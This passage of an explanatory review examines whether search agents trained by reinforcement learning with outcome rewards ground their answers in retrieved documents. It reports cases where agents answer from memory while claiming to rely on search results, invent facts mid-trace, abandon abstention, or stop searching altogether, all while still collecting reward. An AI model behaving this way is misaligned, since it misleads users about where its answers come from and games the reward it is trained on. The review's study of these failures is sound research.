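# Whether the answers of search agents trained by reinforcement learning are supported by the documents they retrieve

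## How search agents are trained, and what it means for an answer to be supported

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results before answering a question. Language models already store many facts from training, which researchers call parametric memory. Developers add search because this memory has gaps and goes out of date, and because search lets readers check an answer against a page. That check is useful only if the page supports the answer, meaning that the page alone is enough to establish it.

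Many search agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, not on where the answer came from. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method that much later work copies or compares against. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) says that Search-R1 and two similar agents, DeepResearcher and R1-Searcher, all assume that rewarding final answers also teaches a model to search well, and calls this assumption "questionable".

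### One trace

A trace is the full record of one attempt at a question. In Search-R1, it consists of four kinds of tagged block: thoughts, search queries, retrieved information and the answer. The prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search if it lacks some knowledge, and to give its answer without explanation. When the model closes a search block, the surrounding software pauses it, sends the query to the search engine, inserts the top three passages as an information block and resumes the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer block or has taken four actions.

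Jin and colleagues print a trace for a two-step question, which asks for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance "Curious" was born. A comparison model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent first searched for information on the fragrance and retrieved a passage describing Curious as a Britney Spears perfume. It then searched for Spears's birthplace and retrieved a passage saying she was born in McComb, Mississippi. That was enough to answer the question, but the agent ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. It may also have been a wasted step, since the reward does not penalize searching.

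The retrieved passages contain both links in that chain. Another trace that the paper counts as a success is less clear. The agent was asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. The printed passages include Henry's date of birth, in 1949, but not Hoyer's. The agent searched for Hoyer's birth year, got the same passage again, and wrote that it had "found out" he was born on December 7, 1973. It correctly answered Henry. The paper prints only one passage per search and cuts each one short, so the date may have been in the omitted text. According to the printed passage, Hoyer also played in a collegiate baseball league in 1995, so a reader could infer that he is younger. The answer therefore has some support even if the date has none, and this trace could pass in a study that scores answers but fail in one that scores thoughts.

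### The reward and where it goes

A rollout is an attempt that the training program samples and scores. Jin and colleagues score each rollout by exact match, giving 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after a program has normalised case, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. They give no points for format and use no learned judge, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

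Exact match is crude even as a test of correctness. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent found a passage that describes the album as self-titled and commonly known as "The Blue Album". The agent answered "Weezer", which the passage supports, but it scored zero because the reference answer was "The Blue Album".

Many later studies turn these scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same question, five in Search-R1's GRPO runs. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

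advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of five rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a thought, a query or the answer.

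Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the update, a step called masking, because the model did not write them. The model still reads the passages but is not trained to produce them. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact match over seven benchmarks with masking and 34.3% without it.

Suppose the two correct rollouts in the group reached the answer differently. One searched and copied McComb from a passage, while the other never searched and wrote McComb from memory. Both score 1, and every token in both gets +1.22. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to spot, in which the agent searches, gains nothing from the results and recalls the answer from memory. That rollout gets the same reward, and so would one with an invented birth date in the middle, provided its final answer was correct.

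Outcome reward discourages this kind of invention only when it leads to a wrong answer, as it did in another of the Search-R1 traces. The question asked who directed a film with the actors Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. After two fruitless searches, the agent put the name Sam Peckinpah into a query, though none of the passages printed in the trace had mentioned him. It then wrote that it had found that Peckinpah's "The Wild Bunch" starred both men, and answered Peckinpah. The reference answer was Louis King, so the agent earned no reward.

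*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. If one rollout in five is correct, its advantage is +2. A lucky guess on a hard question can therefore receive more credit per token than a well-documented answer on an easier one. If all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. For that reason *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which trains an agent that also handles images, keeps only questions on which one to three of four trial rollouts succeed. The agent's reward still depends only on whether its final answer is correct.

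By default, Search-R1 uses PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward as the rollout proceeds, so credit can vary from token to token. All of that credit still derives from a single final score, which is the same whether the agent remembered the answer or found it in the retrieved documents.

Exact match also gives zero reward to both a wrong answer and an admission that the evidence is missing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the collection, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. The abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

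Searching is often the easiest way to get the right answer, and in those cases outcome reward indirectly favours it, so most answers from such agents may still be supported by evidence. How strong this effect is remains an empirical question, but there is reason to doubt that it ensures support for every answer. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found correct answers from agents that had retrieved no passage containing the answer.

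### Retrieval, support and dependence

Researchers use "grounding" and "faithfulness" for several different properties, and much apparent disagreement between studies comes from that. Three questions cover most of it:

- **Retrieval:** did the needed evidence appear anywhere in the retrieved pool, that is, among all the documents returned during the trace?
- **Support:** do the answer and the reasoning match the content of those documents?
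- **Dependence:** would the answer have changed if someone had removed or altered the evidence?

An agent can retrieve the right passage and still give an answer that the passage doesn't support. For example, if the agent had received the passage about McComb but answered Kentwood, the Louisiana town where Spears grew up, its answer would have contradicted the passage.

An answer can be supported by a document without depending on it, which is harder to detect. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so reading it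 can't show which one happened. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction within the reasoning itself, between using retrieval to confirm a guess and letting the retrieved evidence change the next action.

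An answer can also depend on a document that does not support it. In one of Search-R1's failed traces, the agent searched for the winner of the second season of the television contest "The Rap Game". The search returned a passage about Chandra Davis, who won the second season of a different programme, "Flavor of Love". The agent wrote that Davis had won "The Rap Game" and gave her stage name as its answer. The passage lacked the needed evidence and contradicted the agent's use of it, but the answer very probably depended on it, because it is hard to see where else the name would have come from. Nobody reran the trace without the passage to check.

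Researchers have to intervene to test dependence, and the details of the intervention can change the result. Cheng and colleagues delete the retrieved passages just before the answer, keep the question, the queries and the thoughts in place, and check whether the model now answers differently. This measures whether the final step still needs the passages. If an earlier thought already states that Spears was born in McComb, the model can copy the answer from there, and the test would show no dependence even though the fact came from a document.

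None of the three properties is the same as truth. This distinction is older than search agents. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined a statement s as attributable to an identified source P if a generic reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately left the quality of the source and the factuality of the statement to other measures.

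A search agent's answer can be well supported by the pages it retrieved and still be false. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection that still contained the correct passage. Across five base models and seven agents trained by reinforcement learning, 58–73% of the answers that had been correct switched to the false claim. An agent that repeats such a claim gives a wrong answer that several retrieved pages support. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as when a model answers "Berlin" and the only page it has is about Berlin's nightlife.

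### How researchers score a trace

String matching is the easiest way to check whether an agent retrieved evidence for an answer. Liu and colleagues count evidence as retrieved if any accepted form of the reference answer appears, ignoring case, in any search result. They tested this method on the annotated supporting documents for 90,447 questions from HotpotQA, a standard benchmark. It missed the answer in 3.61% of cases, and in 0.04% when they excluded yes/no questions, whose answers a reader has to infer. The test didn't measure how often string matching produces false hits, such as counting the nightlife page as evidence for the answer "Berlin".

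An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. It can accept a paraphrase that string matching would reject, but it works best on full sentences, and benchmark answers are often a bare name or date. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to the link between the last thought and the answer in Search-R1's traces. On NQ, a benchmark of everyday questions, string matching passed 80.8% of the pairs and the entailment model passed 58.3%. After checking examples by hand, they concluded the entailment model was rejecting many coherent pairs, and they kept string matching for this link.

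For longer passages and thoughts, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label each case as, for example, supported or unsupported. A judge can detect when a thought ignores or contradicts a passage, which the other tools do poorly. Judges also make mistakes, so a study needs to compare their labels with those of people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one author labelled 100 examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had supplied their training labels, gave the same label for 85 of them. Using one person and 100 examples makes this a limited check, though a fairly typical one for this kind of work.

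Raw agreement flatters a judge when most cases have the same label. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

String matching and the entailment model agreed on 75.6% of the NQ pairs. Given how often each passes a pair, they would agree on about 55% by chance, so kappa is 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Kappa was 0.70 for the 100 hand-labelled examples.

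Kappa can also be low when two raters agree on most cases. An LLM judge and an entailment model agreed 94.7% of the time on whether Search-R1's queries on NQ followed from its thoughts, yet Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.058. They attribute the low value to imbalance, since the two tools approved 93.5% and 95.1% of the queries. Imbalance does lower kappa, but these rates would give a value near 0.5 by the formula above. Unless they averaged the figures in different ways, something else is also lowering kappa.

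### The shared benchmarks

Most of the studies use the same seven sets of questions with short reference answers. The table gives exact-match scores from Jin and colleagues' experiments for three 7-billion-parameter models: one that answers directly, one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and Search-R1.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Direct answer | Trained without search | Search-R1 |
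|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | Queries people typed into Google | 13.4% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 40.8% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | Facts about entities, many of them obscure | 14.0% | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | Mostly two-step questions | 18.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-step questions, including comparisons | 25.0% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | Questions of two to four steps | 3.1% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
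| Bamboogle | Two-step questions | 12.0% | 29.6% | 43.2% |

Search helps on every set, but the model without a search engine still averages 27.6%, nearly two thirds of Search-R1's 43.1%. A model can therefore also earn reward during training by answering from memory, much more often on TriviaQA than on MuSiQue. Part of the score without search must come from guessing, because a comparison question such as the one about Hoyer and Henry offers only two candidates.

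Search-R1 trains on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. It is evaluated on those two datasets and five others, which test how well the training carries over. The seven sets contain 51,713 questions in total, but Bamboogle has only 125. One Bamboogle question therefore changes the score on that set by 0.8 points, and percentages computed only over its correct answers are based on a few dozen cases.

Most of the agents in these studies are small open models, typically Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, that search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, split into about 21 million passages. Liu and colleagues test models with up to 30 billion parameters on the same copy. Using a fixed collection makes experiments repeatable and lets researchers delete or rewrite evidence. But the text is old and well known, so a model released in 2024 has very likely seen much of it in training. What the model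 remembers will therefore often match what it retrieves, and when it does, only an intervention such as changing the documents can show which of the two produced the answer.

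## Counting correct answers for which the evidence was retrieved

Retrieval is the easiest of the three properties to measure. It requires checking, for each correct answer, whether any passage the agent received contained that answer. If none did, the agent probably recalled, guessed or inferred it. Liu and colleagues compared agents before and after Search-R1 training and concluded that outcome reward improves accuracy without improving grounding. Their figures support this conclusion for a small model on two of seven benchmarks. Training raised the proportion of correct answers for which the agent had retrieved evidence on the small model's other five benchmarks and on all seven for a larger model.

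### The hit test

The hit test is Liu and colleagues' string match. A rollout is a hit if any accepted form of the reference answer, called an alias, appears in the text the agent received, and a miss otherwise. That text is the top three passages, cut off at 1,024 tokens.

Hits and misses combine with right and wrong answers to give four types of rollout. The examples come from the paper's appendix.

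| Type | Evidence | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hit | Right | Who wrote "A Theft"? The agent retrieved a passage naming Saul Bellow and gave his name. |
| B | Hit | Wrong | What colour is the cue ball in pool? The passages contained the word "white", but the agent answered "red". |
| C | Miss | Wrong | Who was the screenwriter for "Abandoned"? The agent retrieved passages about other works with similar titles and named the writer of one of them. |
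| D | Miss | Right | Which way does the Earth orbit the Sun? The passages described the orbit but not its direction, and the agent answered "counterclockwise". |

Type B also includes rollouts in which the search hits but the agent runs out of turns before answering. Type D is a correct but unsupported answer, and it earns the same outcome reward as type A. In the example, the agent even began its reply with "Based on the search results".

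Four measures follow from these counts:

- **ToolHit:** the share of all questions on which the agent got a hit.
- **HitAcc:** the share of those hits on which it answered correctly.
- **SupCor:** ToolHit × HitAcc, the share of all questions with both a hit and a correct answer.
- **Grounded share:** SupCor / Acc, where Acc is the share of all questions answered correctly.

For the last three, Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches an alias as a substring, which is more lenient than exact match.

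Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, illustrates the measures. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got hits on 44 questions and answered 21 of them correctly, so ToolHit was 35.2%, HitAcc 47.7% and SupCor 16.8%. It answered 25 questions correctly in all, so its grounded share was 21/25, or 84.0%. After Search-R1 training, it got hits on 24 questions and answered 15 of them correctly. It answered 35 questions correctly in all, so its grounded share fell to 15/35, or 42.9%.

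### What training did to the grounded share

Liu and colleagues used Search-R1's training questions to train Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO, a closely related algorithm. The table gives the grounded share before training, after Search-R1 training, and after training with their correction, Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), which is explained later in this section.

| Benchmark | 3B before | 3B Search-R1 | 3B GCA | 30B before | 30B Search-R1 | 30B GCA |
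|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 89.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | 86.1% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| PopQA | 88.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | 76.8% | 79.3% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7% | 55.1% | 79.2% | 74.5% | 78.4% | 80.1% |
| MuSiQue | 88.3% | 71.8% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Bamboogle | 84.0% | 42.9% | 96.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
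| Published average | 75.0% | 76.9% | 93.4% | 89.3% | 92.3% | 94.1% |

Search-R1 training raised the small model's exact match on every benchmark, and the average rose from 14.0% to 37.4%. The grounded share fell on MuSiQue and Bamboogle and rose on the other five. On MuSiQue, supported correct answers rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.9% of all questions, but the grounded share fell because unsupported correct answers rose more, from about 1% to about 4%. Bamboogle was the only benchmark where the agent gave fewer supported correct answers after training than before.

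The Bamboogle result rests on 25 correct answers before training and 35 after. The difference between the two shares of supported answers has a rough standard error of 11 points, so the 41-point fall is unlikely to be due to the particular questions in the set, but it could be due to chance in a single training run. Liu and colleagues report variation between runs only for GCA, whose exact match on Bamboogle has a standard deviation of 3.7 points over three runs. For the large model, the share of correct answers that were supported rose from 50 of 58 to 55 of 59.

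Despite the two falls, the average grounded share rose only slightly in the published figures, from 75.0% to 76.9%, while supported correct answers rose from 23.8% to 30.2% of questions. Liu and colleagues calculate the average SupCor by multiplying the average ToolHit by the average HitAcc. Averaging the seven SupCor values instead gives a grounded share of 79.0% before training and 81.9% after. Averaging the seven grounded shares directly gives a fall, from 79.9% to 77.1%, because Bamboogle, with only 125 questions, then counts as much as any other set. If every question counts equally, the grounded share rises from about 76% to about 86%.

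Exact match also overstates the effect of training. Before training, more than half of the small model's answers that passed the lenient test failed exact match, presumably because the model put extra words around the answer. Lenient accuracy rose by only about 7.6 points, from 31.7% to 39.3%. By the published averages, supported correct answers account for 6.4 of those points. So most of the gain was in supported answers, at least in the weak sense that the answer string appeared somewhere in the agent's search results.

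Hit rates can also differ between studies that use nearly the same recipe. *Beyond Outcome Reward* applied a similar string test to a Qwen2.5-3B agent trained on exact match and found hits on 59.5% of questions. Liu and colleagues found hits on 45.8%, although exact-match scores were about the same (36.0% and 37.4%). Some of the gap may come from averaging, since weighting Liu and colleagues' figures by question raises their hit rate to about 52%. *Beyond Outcome Reward* also found that in a third of the 3B agent's misses, the agent had skipped searching, repeated a query or issued an invalid one.

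Worse still, an agent rewarded for correct answers can stop searching entirely, even when this makes its answers worse. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trains systems of several cooperating models, and in one variant the searching model learned from final-answer rewards. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no recorded search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. None of the 20,000 test runs contained a search, but more than 99% still contained reports and a final answer. This happened in a single configuration, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

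### The grounding gap

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for the falls, based on how GRPO distributes credit. Take a group of n rollouts for one question, of which a fraction p are hits. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The grounding gap Δ is the accuracy of the hits minus the accuracy of the misses. Then:

sum of the hits' advantages = n × p × (1 − p) × Δ / σ

By definition, the advantages of the np hits sum to np × (accuracy of the hits − group mean) / σ. The group mean is a weighted average of the two accuracies, with weight p on the hits and 1 − p on the misses, so it is (1 − p) × Δ below the accuracy of the hits. Substituting (1 − p) × Δ for the difference in parentheses gives the formula. The misses' advantages sum to the same amount with the opposite sign, because all the advantages in a group sum to zero.

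Suppose a group has five rollouts, three of them hits:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | σ | Δ | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Sum over the hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hits, neither miss | 0.6 | 0.49 | +1 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +2.45 |
| Two hits, one miss | 0.6 | 0.49 | +1/6 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.41 |
| Two hits, both misses | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1/3 | +0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

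In the first row, only the rollouts that found the evidence answered correctly, so finding it earns a lot of credit. In the second, one rollout that found the evidence answered incorrectly and one that missed it answered correctly from memory, which together remove five sixths of that credit. In the third, both rollouts that missed the evidence answered correctly. Two of the three that found it used it properly, but finding it is still penalised on average across the group. The rollout that found the evidence but answered incorrectly gets an advantage of −2 on every token, including those of its successful search.

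The gap can therefore shrink when the agent answers correctly without evidence or when it finds evidence but answers wrongly. The second case looks more common. In Liu and colleagues' training logs, type D made up only 2–3% of rollouts, so a group with two of them, as in the third row, must be unusual. By contrast, rollouts that ended in a wrong answer accounted for 38–51% of the tokens in searches up to the first hit.

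The identity is algebraic and would hold for any way of splitting a group in two, such as into rollouts with long and short queries, so it cannot show that small or negative gaps caused the falls on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. It also describes summed advantages, whereas the update depends on how each token's probability responds to training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the falls only as consistent with their account. Their account must also explain the five benchmarks where the grounded share rose under the same reward.

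### A correction with a 10% cap

GCA keeps the outcome reward and changes how much of the resulting credit each part of a rollout receives. It separates the searches up to the first hit, all other searches, and the answer. Each token's advantage A then becomes:

A + 0.2 × |A| × w × c

The weight w depends on the type of rollout and the part of it:

| Rollout | Searches up to first hit | Other searches | Answer |
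|---|---|---|---|
| A (hit, right) | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| B (hit, wrong answer) | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| D (miss, right) | none | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The factor c varies by token between 0 and 0.5. It is larger for tokens the model was unsure about when w is positive, such as an unusual query term, and for tokens the model wrote with confidence when w is negative, such as a wrong year. Since w is between −1 and 1, the adjustment is at most 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 10% of the original advantage, so it cannot turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

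Type C rollouts keep their original advantage, because both the search and the answer failed. For type D, the training program first uses queries built from the aliases to check whether the collection contains the answer. If those queries fail too, and no other rollout in the group got a hit, the program excludes the rollout from the update, on the grounds that memory was the only way to answer.

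The correction makes a modest difference in the third row of the example. The successful search in the wrong rollout moves from −2 to −1.9 at best, and the searches in the two right hits move from +0.5 to +0.525. Their sum rises from −1.00 to −0.85, so the net credit for finding evidence in this group is still negative. The answers recalled from memory keep at least 99% of their credit. Liu and colleagues argue that such a small correction can matter because it always pushes useful searches in the same direction, while outcome credit cancels out across rollouts.

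On the small model, the method raised average exact match from 37.4% to 43.1% and the grounded share from 76.9% to 93.4%. Nearly all the gain in supported answers came from finding evidence more often, as ToolHit rose from 45.8% to 64.7% while HitAcc stayed at 66%. When Liu and colleagues merged the two kinds of search, so that the correction no longer favoured searches leading up to the first hit, the grounded share dropped to 82.0% and exact match to 40.3%. This suggests that much of the improvement depends on treating the two kinds of search differently. On the large model, exact match rose from 46.3% to 52.6%, but the grounded share was already 92.3% and rose only to 94.1%.

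The sensitivity tests give a reason for caution about the exact size of these gains. Halving every weight w has the same effect on the formula as halving the factor 0.2, so the two settings should perform alike, but they averaged 41.2% and 43.7% exact match. Unless the runs differed in some other way, variation between runs is larger than the standard deviation of 0.6 points that Liu and colleagues report over three runs. The gain of 5.7 points over Search-R1 is still more than twice the 2.5-point difference between the two settings.

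GCA also trains on the hit test that later scores it, and earlier attempts to reward hits directly give some reason to worry about this. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added 0.1 to the reward of a wrong answer if the agent had retrieved a passage containing the right one. Average exact match fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the fourth. When *Beyond Outcome Reward* trained an agent on hits alone, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then collapsed, while the hit rate kept rising. GCA's accuracy, by contrast, rose along with its hits, which suggests that many of the extra hits were useful, but the accuracy figures don't show how many were real evidence.

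### Matches that are not evidence, and evidence that does not match

The hit test can accept a passage that mentions the answer without supporting it, which makes the grounded share too high. It can also reject a passage that supports the answer in different words, which makes the share too low.

Liu and colleagues audited the answer aliases for all 169,615 training questions. About 15.7% of the questions had an alias of four characters or fewer, and 9.6% had one made up only of digits. If the answer is a year, a passage that mentions that year for any reason counts as a hit. Another 3.2% were yes/no questions, for which a string match means very little. The test looks for the letters anywhere, so "no" also matches "north" and "known".

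The audit's check on annotated HotpotQA documents found that the test rarely misses an ordinary answer, but it also shows how often the test matches an answer by accident. The test failed on 3,269 questions, all but 34 of them yes/no questions. The other 2,246 of the 5,481 yes/no questions in HotpotQA's training set, or 41%, counted as hits. Supporting documents hardly ever state the answer to a yes/no question, so nearly all of these matches must be accidental. In a single run, retraining the small model without yes/no questions raised exact match on NQ and HotpotQA by about 0.7 points after 100 steps. The accidental matches therefore seem to do little harm to training, though they still distort the measurement.

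Comparison questions have a related problem because they already contain the answer. For the Search-R1 question about whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, any passage that gives Henry's full name counts as a hit, even if it doesn't give a date of birth. Liu and colleagues suggest that yes/no and comparison answers partly explain the low grounded share on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which stays near 80% even for the corrected agents. On that dataset, the errors may mostly be missed evidence, since an agent can infer a "yes" from two passages that never contain the word.

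One of the paper's examples of a hit is open to doubt. The paper treats the cue-ball question as a case where the agent found the evidence and misused it. But the only white cue balls mentioned in the printed extracts are those used in kaisa, a Finnish game, so the agent had arguably not yet found evidence about pool.

Two studies outside this line of work compared string matches with human judgement. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports on 20 NQ questions for which one of the top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of these cases, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people label whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question in 115 deliberately difficult cases. The string test had a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 75.8%, which corresponds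 to 7 false matches out of 54 and 15 misses among the 62 cases with sufficient text. Their definition counts text that gives a plausible but wrong answer as sufficient, so some of the 15 misses may be disagreements about the answer.

Neither error rate applies directly to a trained agent's correct answers, because an agent that answers correctly is more likely to have had real evidence. But both rates are large compared with the two-point rise in the average grounded share after Search-R1 training. The errors also may not cancel when comparing results before and after training, because retrieving more text makes an accidental match more likely.

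The test is also weak on multi-step questions, because it checks only whether the final answer appears in the retrieved text. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the castle in the birthplace of the performer of "The Speckless Sky". The agent found that the performer was Jane Siberry but failed to find where she was born. It then searched for well-known castles in Canada and retrieved a passage about Casa Loma, the reference answer, but ran out of turns before answering. If it had answered "Casa Loma", the rollout would have counted as a grounded success, even though the agent had retrieved nothing linking Siberry to the city where Casa Loma stands.

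The hit test also misses necessary evidence that doesn't contain the answer, such as the passage about Siberry, which doesn't mention the castle. *CoSearch* (2026), which trains a document ranker alongside the agent, notes the same problem in labels made by matching the final answer. *SEEDS* (2026) avoids it on HotpotQA by crediting the pages that annotators marked as supporting facts, whether or not they contain the answer. Unmarked pages that contain the answer count neither for nor against the agent.

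In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built questions with an annotated passage for every step, so the passages an agent retrieves can be compared directly with those it needs. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent retrieved passages identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and describing Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty. These passages contained the answer, but not the fact needed to support it, that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

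The answer string appeared in 54% of 3,840 training rollouts. When Huang and colleagues credited a step only if the agent had also retrieved evidence for the steps before it, the average rollout covered 21% of the chain. The first figure is a share of rollouts and the second a share of steps, so they can't be compared directly. The stricter measure is also biased, because it counts only particular annotated paragraphs and ignores other pages that state the same fact. Even so, the grounded share would probably be much lower if it were based on complete chains rather than answer strings. In a separate test on 1,200 questions, an agent trained only on outcome reward retrieved all the annotated evidence for 142 and none of it for 616.

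In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested six open models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions for which annotators had identified documents sufficient to derive the answer. On the same question, agents that retrieved this evidence were right most of the time, and those that missed it almost never were. By contrast, the 3B Search-R1 agent was right on 20 of the 101 Bamboogle questions (about 20%) for which it missed the evidence. Liu and Zhu's models were all far larger and were trained differently, but much of the contrast probably comes from the questions. When an answer is hard to recall or guess, an agent will have retrieved evidence for nearly every question it gets right. A high grounded share on such questions is therefore a poor indication of whether the agent would rely on evidence when it could more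 easily recall or guess the answer.

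## Checking each thought against the documents before it

The hit test records what an agent retrieved, but not whether the agent then misread, ignored or contradicted it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues score the text an agent writes between searches. The paper was first released in October 2025, but the figures below come from the May 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

In one study, an LLM judge accepted only 56.4% of the thoughts that Search-R1 wrote after reading search results on HotpotQA. Some of the failures are much more serious than others, and the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused them.

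### Three links in a trace

The framework asks a separate question about each of three links:

- **Thought to query:** does a search query follow from the thought just before it?
- **Information to thought:** does the thought after a search use the results?
- **Thought to answer:** does the final answer follow from the last thought?

To check the thought-to-query link, Xu and colleagues use an entailment model to test whether the query follows from the thought. A sensible query often doesn't follow strictly from a thought, so they also ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the thought motivates the query. A query fails if it has nothing to do with the thought.

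Xu and colleagues' own examples suggest that they are generous in judging whether a query follows from a thought. One question asks for the genre associated with Wim Schuhmacher. The agent wrote that he was a known filmmaker who worked in short video, and its next query began "It is Real Time Part". They present this trace as one whose queries follow from its thoughts.

The information-to-thought link is the only one of the three that involves documents, and an LLM judge is its only scorer. In the paper's example of a failure, the agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its search returned a passage about the banker Walter E. Sachs, the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband or his title and said it would try a different approach, but then repeated its first query word for word. It answered "partner", the position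 the passage gives for Walter.

The evidence contradicts only part of this thought, although Xu and colleagues say that the contradiction is clear. The thought leaves out Samuel Sachs, who was presumably the husband, but it is correct that the passage gives no title for him.

The paper describes a stricter test than the one in the prompt it prints for the judge. In the description, the judge flags thoughts that ignore or contradict the results or make unsupported claims. Under the printed prompt, the judge checks only whether the model "considers the retrieved information". A judge that took the prompt literally would have to accept the Goldman thought, because it names Walter Sachs and his family. It would also have to accept the Search-R1 agent that named Chandra Davis as the winner of the wrong contest, because that agent considered the passage even though it got it wrong. Claude may well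 apply a stricter standard than the prompt requires, but it is safer to take a pass as evidence that the agent engaged with the results than as evidence that the results support the thought.

Xu and colleagues check the link from thought to answer with a string match rather than the entailment model. An answer passes if it appears in the last thought. The Schuhmacher trace fails this check because the agent settled on "parapsychology" and "Real Time Part" in its last thought but answered "reality television".

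This link compares the answer only with the agent's own words, not with any document. The wrong answer "Sam Peckinpah", which a Search-R1 agent reached by inventing a claim about a film's cast, would pass because it appears in the agent's thought. An answer from memory also passes if the agent writes it in a thought first. A high score therefore shows that the agent's answer agrees with its last thought, but not whether the documents support either one.

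Even a thought that only repeats a comparison question, without reaching a conclusion, can pass the string match, because the question contains both possible answers.

An answer can reasonably be considered supported if the last thought reports the documents accurately and the answer follows from that thought. But the published scores are averaged separately for each link, so they don't show how many traces pass at every link. The judge is also given only one set of results and the thought after it, which makes it hard to assess a thought that combines the latest passage with a fact from two searches earlier.

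### Scores for existing agents

Xu and colleagues scored published versions of three agents. ReSearch is trained much like Search-R1. One version starts from a base model and another from a model already tuned to follow instructions. DeSA, proposed in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, is trained in two stages, the first rewarding only hits and the second only exact match. Xu and colleagues describe all three agents as trained on outcome rewards, which isn't quite true of DeSA.

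The table gives exact match and the share of links that passed on HotpotQA, with one column for NQ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the first two links, and the last was scored with the string match.

| Agent | Exact match | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer | Information to thought (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| Search-R1 7B with format reward | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% | 24.1% |
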